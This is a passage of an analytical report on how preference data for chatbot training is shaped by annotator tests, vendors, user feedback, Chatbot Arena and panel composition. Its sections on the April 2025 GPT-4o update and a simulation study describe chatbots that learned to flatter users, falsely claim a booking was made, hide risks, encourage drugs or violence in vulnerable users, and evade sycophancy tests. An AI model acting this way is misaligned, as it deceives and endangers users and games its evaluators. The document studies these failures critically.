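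Testing annotators against prepared answers can change the preference data, as a version of the earlier protest example shows. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer an answer that criticises the government and 30 prefer a neutral one. The vendor hides 20 test questions in the work and drops anyone who gets fewer than 17 right. Five of the questions concern politics, and the client has decided that the neutral answer is correct in all five. Among annotators who get the other 15 right, those who prefer neutral answers score 20, while those who prefer critical answers score 15 and lose the job.

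If all 70 critics leave, the critical answer gets no votes. If half leave and the other half work out what the vendor wants and comply, the neutral answer wins by 65 to 0. A less thorough test might remove only 50 critics, in which case the neutral answer would win by 30 to 20 and the best-fitting reward gap would be ln(20/30) = −0.41. In the first version of the example, a written rule produced the same gap by making 30 annotators switch their votes. With this test, nobody switches, and removing 41 critics is enough to put the neutral answer ahead. The developer then fits its reward model to the remaining votes, which no longer show how the original panel was divided.

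The result depends on who writes the tests. If three of the 20 questions were political instead of five, the critics would score 17 and stay. Comparing annotators with the majority would have the opposite effect in this example, since it would penalise the 30 who prefer the neutral answer. Asking annotators the same question twice is fairer to dissenters, because those who choose the critical answer both times pass.

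Miceli and Posada documented these checks but did not measure how many sincere judgements the checks removed. They found that workers adapted through groups that circulated guides in Spanish on how to keep a high accuracy score. Many of these groups also advised members on how to avoid diverging from the majority.

### From images to chatbot answers

Most tasks in the two studies involved labelling images, video or short texts. The task closest to preference annotation asked workers to compare two lists of search suggestions and choose the better one. The platform that offered it timed workers' judgements but, unlike the other two platforms, let them write comments.

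Vendors that sell preference data also emphasize agreement. OpenTrain AI's *Sourcing RLHF Preference Data That Works* advises that at least seven or eight of ten qualified annotators should agree on a comparison. By that standard, a panel split 60 to 40 has produced poor data, even if the split accurately reflects opinion. Another vendor, Claru, advertises for annotators who will attend a weekly meeting to align on rubric changes and difficult cases. These are sales and recruitment pages, so they are better evidence of what customers want than of how annotators behave.

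Some developers have demanded less agreement. According to Coyne, Anthropic's 2022 project chose annotators mainly for the sophistication and variety of the conversations they wrote, and banned only a few for very poor work. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that these annotators agreed 63% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but the two groups judged different material, so the gap doesn't show how much agreement OpenAI's screening produced.

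The best-known recent accounts of rating chatbots come from workers at GlobalLogic. The company, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs about 1,400 raters for Google, according to The Nation (2025). The *Guardian* interviewed ten current and former workers, one of whom had to complete dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each, according to a passage quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* is by someone who had rated answers for other vendors, and who also found the deadlines too short and never learned whose model the work was for.

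Time pressure and secrecy therefore affect at least some chatbot work as well as image labelling. These accounts give less support to the finding about prepared answers, because they don't explain how the vendors scored raters' preferences. Some chatbot raters have more influence than the Venezuelan workers did. Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who worked at GlobalLogic, rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

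GlobalLogic later fired Levario. Workers allege that the company had banned internal social channels after raters began to organise, and that he kept using them (HR Grapevine, 2025). A union also filed a federal complaint accusing Hitachi of firing a Google contract worker for starting conversations about wages (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). Neither allegation concerns a disputed label, but raters who cannot talk to one another will find it harder to discover that colleagues also think a guideline is wrong.

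The larger surveys were not designed to study preference data. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partners surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that the bad conditions known from poorer countries were widespread there too. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) drew on 81 workers, 83% of whom were unemployed at the time. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reached 134 Kenyan workers through a channel run by a workers' collective. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan informants through online workers' groups and personal referrals. People with grievances may be more likely to join such groups or answer such surveys, so the results show that these conditions exist in several countries but not how common they are.

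*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes that direct evidence on the working conditions of people who rank chatbot answers is still limited, and that nobody yet knows whether those conditions affect the rankings. Conditions also vary widely. IBTimes Australia reports that some of OpenAI's reviewers earn more than $50 an hour. Better-paid annotators are presumably freer to object, though their work may be no more secure. The first-person account *I Work in Hollywood* describes a training project that was meant to last two months but ended without notice after two weeks.

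### Who owns the vendors and who buys from them

The leading AI developers send much of their annotation work to a few large vendors, although SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, counts almost 500 firms that collect or label data for AI. The developers also care who owns those vendors. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work for Meta. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to take its business elsewhere, and OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale.

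These customers had good reason to leave, because a vendor sees the prompts, answers and guidelines for its clients' unreleased models, and Scale's new part-owner was a competitor. Their departure helped rivals such as Surge AI, which had reportedly already overtaken Scale in revenue. Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, also grew quickly by supplying professionals to AI developers, and investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025.

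Concentration among vendors could change the data even if no one falsifies a label. If several developers rely on the same vendor, the same people, trained the same way, may rate answers for competing chatbots and miss the same errors. A developer that owns part of a vendor could also learn what its rivals tell annotators to prefer, or get the best annotators for itself.

To find out whether this has happened, a researcher could send identical comparisons and guidelines to several vendors, or compare one developer's data before and after it changed vendor. None of the interview studies and surveys described above did either. Outsiders would struggle to, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, according to SOMO. Even knowing the vendor might not reveal who employs the workers. *Where does AI come from* (2025) describes chains of contractors,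 brokers and suppliers between clients and workers in France and, to a lesser extent, Venezuela.

xAI relied on a large annotation team of its own. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 generalist tutors, who lost access to its systems as soon as they received the email, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and advertised for people in science and engineering. Some of the tutors it already had came from other fields. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes Khaleda Khan, a Canadian who spent four or five months looking for media work before she joined xAI.

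The change may well have improved Grok's technical training data, since a physicist is a better judge of a physics answer than a generalist. But a science degree does not obviously qualify someone to judge whether an answer about immigration is fair. The layoffs may have left fewer people to make such judgements, or xAI may have given that work to a model. xAI did not say in its announcement who would take it over.

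### Annotators who break the rules

Pay and supervision don't give companies complete control over how contractors work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. All three said reviewers must not use AI in their work, two said people had lost their jobs for using it, and one said colleagues used it "all the time".

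The evidence that contractors use AI to do their work is good, although the contractors were anonymous. Cox also obtained internal documents, and one contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three contractors, said it removes anyone it catches. How often this happens is much less certain, because the estimate comes from one person and undetected cheating isn't recorded. The practice dates back to at least 2023, when Fortune reported that many contractors on Mechanical Turk had started to use AI for their labelling.

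An annotator who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better records the chatbot's preference as their own. If the chatbot comes from a company other than the one buying the annotations, that other company's guidelines influence the data. If OpenAI is the buyer and the annotator uses ChatGPT, OpenAI pays for a human opinion but receives its own model's preference. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* notes that using language models can make workers' output more alike. Annotators who cheat in this way may therefore disagree with each other less than those who follow the instructions.

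To enforce the ban, OpenAI's contractors have reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Reviewers are not allowed to tell annotators why they suspect them, since that would help cheats avoid detection. This makes it hard for an honest annotator who happens to write like a chatbot to contest an accusation.

The contractor mentioned earlier, who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, had worked for several AI companies. In an interview with Cox, the contractor doubted that these ratings made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. A simple calculation supports that doubt. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer one answer, and a tenth of the panel, drawn proportionally from both sides, votes against its real preference. The answer's share falls to 66% and the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66, but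 the same answer still wins. Half the panel would have to vote this way to cancel the majority, whereas a guideline that pushes everyone in one direction could reverse it by changing only 21 votes in 100.

One contractor's anonymous confession shows that sabotage can go unnoticed for a while. It doesn't show how many others do the same, and nobody outside the company can check which answers this contractor chose.

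### When strict instructions are ordinary quality control

Vendors can reply that these practices are how anyone gets reliable data. Cecilia, who labelled street scenes on one of the Venezuelan platforms, learned in training that a self-driving car could crash if she labelled a police car as an ordinary one. Eva, the founder of the Sofia vendor, said errors came more from people understanding the same task differently than from laziness. Annotators themselves often wanted more instruction. Those in Buenos Aires and Sofia found their work easier with clear guidelines and fewer categories, and felt overwhelmed without them.

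This reply is convincing when an answer can be right or wrong regardless of the client, as with the police car. It also works when a developer openly wants its own policy applied, as in Coyne's extension model.

The reply is weaker when a developer presents the result as what people prefer. Gonzalo's client could have learned that Latin American readers found a sentence hateful, but it marked that judgement as an error and so found out only whether he could predict its opinion. Low pay and the threat of a ban made him more likely to predict it correctly, so high accuracy scores would be poor evidence that annotators agreed with the client.

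Developers can enforce a rule and still learn how many annotators disagree with it if they ask about the rule separately. In a 2022 project that Coyne discusses, DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A vendor could score annotators on questions like that, then ask which answer they prefer without scoring that choice.

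## Feedback from the users of deployed products

Companies shape the feedback they get from a chatbot's users by choosing which reactions to record, whose conversations to use and how much weight to give them. The users themselves judge answers without the pressures that annotators face, since nobody gives them rating guidelines or fires them for disagreeing with a client. Their reactions therefore look like good evidence of what people want, though users sometimes reward answers that harm them.

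### How use becomes a training signal

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sometimes ChatGPT shows them two answers and asks which is better, which produces the same kind of record as a comparison by a paid rater. How often users come back is also a form of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns among the things the company measures in A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the old version.

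A/B tests affect which version a company releases. Companies can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, but these don't fit standard RLHF, which uses comparisons between answers, because each rating applies to only one answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like the good ones and less likely to write answers like the bad ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) says such data attracts companies because it is free, it can help adapt answers to each user, and training on it may make people use the product more.

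A company can also train directly on whether people keep using its product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how Chai, a maker of companion chatbots, trained a reward model on signs of user engagement. Chai's system then rejected drafts that the reward model scored poorly. The researchers reported that this made conversations up to 70% longer.

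Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from users who choose to click. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, and 100 love it while 900 find it slightly irritating. If 20% of the first group click thumbs-up and 1% of the second click thumbs-down, the company records 20 votes for the answer and 9 against. The approval rate is 69%, even though nine in ten people disliked the answer.

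### Whose conversations the company uses

Default settings determine much of the sample, since many people never change them. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off, but it trains on business customers' conversations only if they agree to share them. According to OpenAI's help pages, when someone rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if that person has opted out.

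Anthropic did not train on consumers' conversations by default until it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked existing users whether to allow this, with the permission already switched on. The users Anthropic describes as having opted in therefore include anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch. The company keeps the conversations of users who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse.

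If only a tenth of users ever change a data-sharing setting, a company receives data from at least 90% of them when sharing is on by default, and from at most 10% when it is off by default. The larger sample is probably more representative, because people who volunteer their conversations are likely to be enthusiasts. But it still has gaps, because the developer usually learns nothing from the corrections of people whose employer has a business account. These can include hospital and law firm staff, who are good judges of medical and legal answers.

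### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised everything. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI recognised this behaviour as a risk to mental health.

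OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, gave more detail. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, covering things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it didn't say what that signal was.

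An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, even though the annotators behind the primary signal still prefer the frank one.

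OpenAI called this an early assessment. It has not published a comparison between the released model and one trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal mattered. The signal may not explain everything, because the flattery began before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the late-March version to which OpenAI returned was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Thumbs may already have played some part in the earlier flattery, since OpenAI's first account described them as a normal way of teaching its models.

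OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The April version did well in its automated tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's own *Model Spec* discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Users in the A/B test liked the new version. Only the staff who tried it by hand raised an alarm, and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

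To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the March version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testing by hand, and let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could fix the problem if people eventually tire of flattery, but some don't. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the April version, so that version would also have scored better on return visits. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people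 who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, frequent use is poor evidence that a chatbot is helping someone.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, and some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought the old model back, then scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, but some of them protested. For these users, a thumbs-up reflected real approval. A developer that treated users as an authority in Coyne's sense would have to let them keep the flattery, but one that wanted evidence of what was good for them would have to look beyond their ratings.

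### A commercial motive or a bad measure

OpenAI's two accounts describe a measurement error. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add evidence that business goals affected which measurements the company trusted. OpenAI had tracked use by the hour, day, week and month since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, won the A/B test because users preferred its answers and came back more often, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company released it.

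This suggests that commercial interests influenced OpenAI's choice between versions. It does not show that OpenAI wanted a model that flattered users, or that it used return visits as a reward during training. The reward signal OpenAI disclosed came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and return visits mattered later, when it chose which version to release. A spokesperson said OpenAI tracked return visits because people return to a product they find useful. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, and its next default model flattered users less, which made it somewhat less popular.

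The pressure continued after April. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This warning came too late to explain the April update, but it is the clearest evidence of a conflict between growth and less flattering answers. The record best supports the explanation that OpenAI relied on a bad measure in April, and found it easy to believe because it also pointed to growth.

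### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams and colleagues had tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to win its users' approval. Their experiments are now dated because they used small models from 2024, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Other language models played the users, writing their replies and rating the chatbot. The researchers repeatedly collected conversations, labelled the best-rated as good and the worst-rated as bad, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO.

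The researchers chose four situations in which approval and good advice could conflict. In one, a travel-booking tool failed, but the simulated user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, the chatbot learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. And when users in a therapy-like conversation wanted to take drugs or commit violence, it learned to encourage them.

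The researchers also tested the therapy chatbot with only some users rewarding bad advice, because the result would be less worrying if it required all of them to. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the chatbot still learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. If vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of caution, a chatbot that encourages everyone earns 2% approval and one that always urges caution earns 98%. One that tells the groups apart and gives each what it approves of earns 100%, so training favours it.

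The chatbot could tell vulnerable users from others because their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on it. The effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints and distinguished the groups another way. Real users give such clues in what they write, and some products store them in a memory. An annotator who rates a stranger's conversation reveals much less, so paid feedback is harder to exploit this way.

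Two safeguards worked poorly. First, the researchers mixed in data from ordinary safety training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful, yet it scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which would have falsely reassured a developer relying on them. Second, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by suggesting that the weather in New York might be bad. The filter didn't remove these conversations because hesitation about a trip looks harmless.

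The simulation shows that training can produce these behaviours, but it does not measure how often they occur in real products. The researchers tested only simulated users, which they had prompted to reward bad advice. Two later studies examined real people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. They rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again, although it made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or making their decisions for them. Neither study retrained a chatbot on these ratings, but both found that people rated potentially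 harmful responses more highly, which makes such training dangerous.

### Chatbot Arena and unequal access to its data

Companies also get users' judgements from outside their own products. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into a score for each model.

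*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, known as battles, and 243 models. It estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received an estimated 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs. The study's lead authors work for Cohere, a competitor of these companies, and began it after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared unusually rarely.

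The shares count the battles in which a company's models took part, so they measure access to prompts better than access to votes. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends it. When another firm hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the prompts and votes involving that model. Companies could also collect more prompts by entering more models. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one test version to 19.4% with three.

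Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. Each company saw only its own private models' scores, which no one else could see, and it could publish the best model and withdraw the rest.

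To measure the effect of training on Arena data, researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, using training sets that contained 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, these versions beat a small Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The gain did not carry over to a general knowledge test, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

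Arena objected that a model rather than human voters had judged the ArenaHard answers. This is a serious limitation, because the judge may favour the style of answer that models learn from Arena data. Singh and colleagues reply in effect with an earlier finding that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena's voters do, with a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation came from other models and might be weaker for models trained on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model with Arena-like prompts, but weak evidence of how much it raises the model's score with human voters.

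Arena also complained that the researchers had put open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when it was really 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about how to define "open". Singh and colleagues put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9% and that of models with downloadable weights but less openness at 29.7%. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Another disagreement concerns how predictable the prompts are. In defence of its rankings, LMArena said about 70% of each month's prompts were new, so no developer could plan for them. A developer might have seen the other roughly 30% before. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

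Arena's voters also differ from the general public. Many are software developers, and one published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that trains on Arena data learns what these voters like, which may help with a coding assistant but is a poor guide to what teachers or patients want.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

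Private testing can raise a published score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a model's true score is 1200, but each test returns either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. A company that tests the model once and publishes the result will report 1200 on average. If the company tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, it reports 1190 only when both tests return 1190, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is therefore ¼ × 1190 + ¾ × 1210 = 1205.

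Real scores vary more smoothly. The table assumes that every version is equally good and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The inflation is proportional to the standard deviation. Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits a standard deviation of about 5. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that testing 10 versions raised the score by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 versions raised it by about 50. Under the same assumptions, these gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena fairly objected that the researchers had chosen the variation in their simulation.

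Cohere also entered two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

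New votes reduce the inflation because they don't depend on the lucky test. If a model starts 20 points too high and then receives as many new votes as it had before, its score will be 10 points too high on average. The inflation matters most in the weeks after a release, when companies advertise their rankings.

Real differences between versions last longer. Arena argued that a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means the model that Arena's voters prefer, so choosing among 27 versions moves the product towards those voters' taste even if the company never trains on their votes. OpenAI's choice of HH worked similarly.

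In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version to the site separately.

### What Arena changed

Arena denied having an unstated policy that favoured large companies. Its 2024 policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests its earlier wording had left this unclear. Arena also pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is evidence against simple favouritism, although some of Cohere's tests were part of the study.

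In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena also started to remove votes from people whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal. This should filter out random clicking, but like any vendor's quality check, it gives Arena power over which judgements count.

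LMArena also changed how often it shows each model. Under its September 2025 rules, it showed high-scoring models more often, which gave their developers more data. By April 2026, Arena normally gave public models an equal chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading ones. Developers could still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but the 2026 rules include neither change. Arena also still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models, so a company that tests more versions can collect more data.

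Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chats into battles, and votes from these chats have counted towards the rankings since May. The votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases in most of its rankings of text and image models. A developer that used the raw votes as preference data would need to do the same, or it would train its model partly on where an answer appeared on the screen.

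Arena's interests have also changed. It sells evaluations based on the votes of unpaid users to AI developers and other businesses, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that these sales reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. Arena's chief executive said it competes "for the same dollar" as Surge, Scale AI and Mercor. The companies Arena ranks are therefore also its customers, which gives it a reason not to restrict private testing. This is not evidence that it alters scores for them, and it has published the code that calculates its rankings.

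### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a company another reason to care how long people use its product. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began in February with adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. It promised to label ads and keep them separate from answers, not to let them influence answers, and not to let advertisers see conversations. It also said it would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. These promises rule out the auction designs described earlier, in which advertisers pay to change the text of an answer.

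Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of ads. It argued that even ads that did not affect the answers would encourage a company to maximise the time people spend with its chatbot. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It could still pursue a target for daily users, like the one it set in October 2025, because a person can visit every day and leave quickly. More daily visits also create more opportunities to show ads.

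No public evidence links advertising revenue to preference data. The published excerpts from leaked rating guidelines contain no instruction to favour an advertiser, and OpenAI released the sycophantic update nine months before it announced ads. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads, but this moves data from the chatbot to the advertising business, not from advertisers into training.

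An indirect link would be harder to detect. A company could keep advertisers away from its annotators and still release whichever version brought people back most often. OpenAI chose a version this way in April 2025, before ChatGPT had ads. To find out whether advertising had changed such decisions, an outsider would need A/B test results from before and after the ads began, including those for versions the company rejected. OpenAI has published none of these results.

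## Experiments that change who rates or who writes the rules

Developers rarely publish what would have happened if they had asked different people or applied different rules. Academic researchers, and sometimes the companies themselves, have tried to find out by changing one part of the feedback and keeping the rest as constant as they could. Most of these experiments use small public models. They show which choices can change a result, but they don't reliably predict how large the change would be in ChatGPT or Claude.

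### Choosing the people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023, along with their ratings of the models' answers. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, read answers from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, but they asked participants to spend some conversations on their values or on something controversial, so the data include many exchanges about abortion, religion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

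The models' ranking depended on who rated them and what the raters talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals to engage scored lower, which presumably hurt cautious models in political conversations.

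Some of this movement is chance, since random samples of 100 people from the same pool also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Most regions in the data also consist of only a few countries. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes a much larger study of 28 newer models, with 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States sampled by age, ethnicity and political party. Its size makes it easier to separate real differences between groups from chance.

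Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone else. They repeatedly drew a panel from the American or British participants, let it pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other people liked that model. Larger panels tended to choose better. In the American data, all-male panels of 100 chose models that served the whole sample worse than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. All-white panels appeared to do better than representative ones for the American sample as a whole but worse for participants who were not white, a loss that a company would miss if it judged its panel only by average satisfaction.

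No panel could have pleased most people. In the American sample, participants chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

PRISM's participants chose among finished models, so the simulation is closer to how OpenAI selected a ChatGPT version by A/B test than to training. The simulation also assumes that each participant wanted at least one of the answers offered.

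### Choosing the answers

Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it is shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots fail to offer an answer that people would choose. Most of the researchers work at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and picked one of four answers to each.

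The researchers had prepared three of the four answers in each set to differ in values. In most sets, these three stood at the two ends and the middle of one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the second from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. The fourth answer was the default response from Meta's Llama 3.3.

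In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models occupied.

This matters for preference data because the answers that annotators compare usually come from such models. If a grieving user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that mentions their faith. When the researchers drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. A developer could therefore hire only religious annotators and still learn little about how much they want religious answers.

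A training experiment tested this directly by keeping PRISM's prompts and changing only the candidate answers. The first set of answers came from repeatedly sampling one Llama model, and the second was PRISM's original collection from 21 models. For the third, the researchers told the same Llama model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. A judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked the answer in each pair that was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on those choices.

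Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets hardly differed from the originals. The judge preferred answers from models fine-tuned on the third set to the originals' answers about 70 to 90% of the time. Giving one instruction to a single model had a larger effect than drawing answers from 21 models.

The judge was software, and when tested on hand-labelled pairs it was right 86% of the time on the traditional-secular scale and 78% on the other. It also graded the trained models, so the win rates may partly reflect its errors. But it judged all three sets, so those errors are unlikely to explain why only one of them worked. The developer has a more basic power here than in the Borda example, because no method of counting votes can recover a preference that annotators had no chance to express.

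Meta used the new method to collect *Community Alignment*, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so anyone using the data can see how their choices differed.

### Training on one group's ratings

The next step is to train separate models on different people's judgements. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. All participants rated answers from the same pool, generated by a model without safety training. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants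 rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

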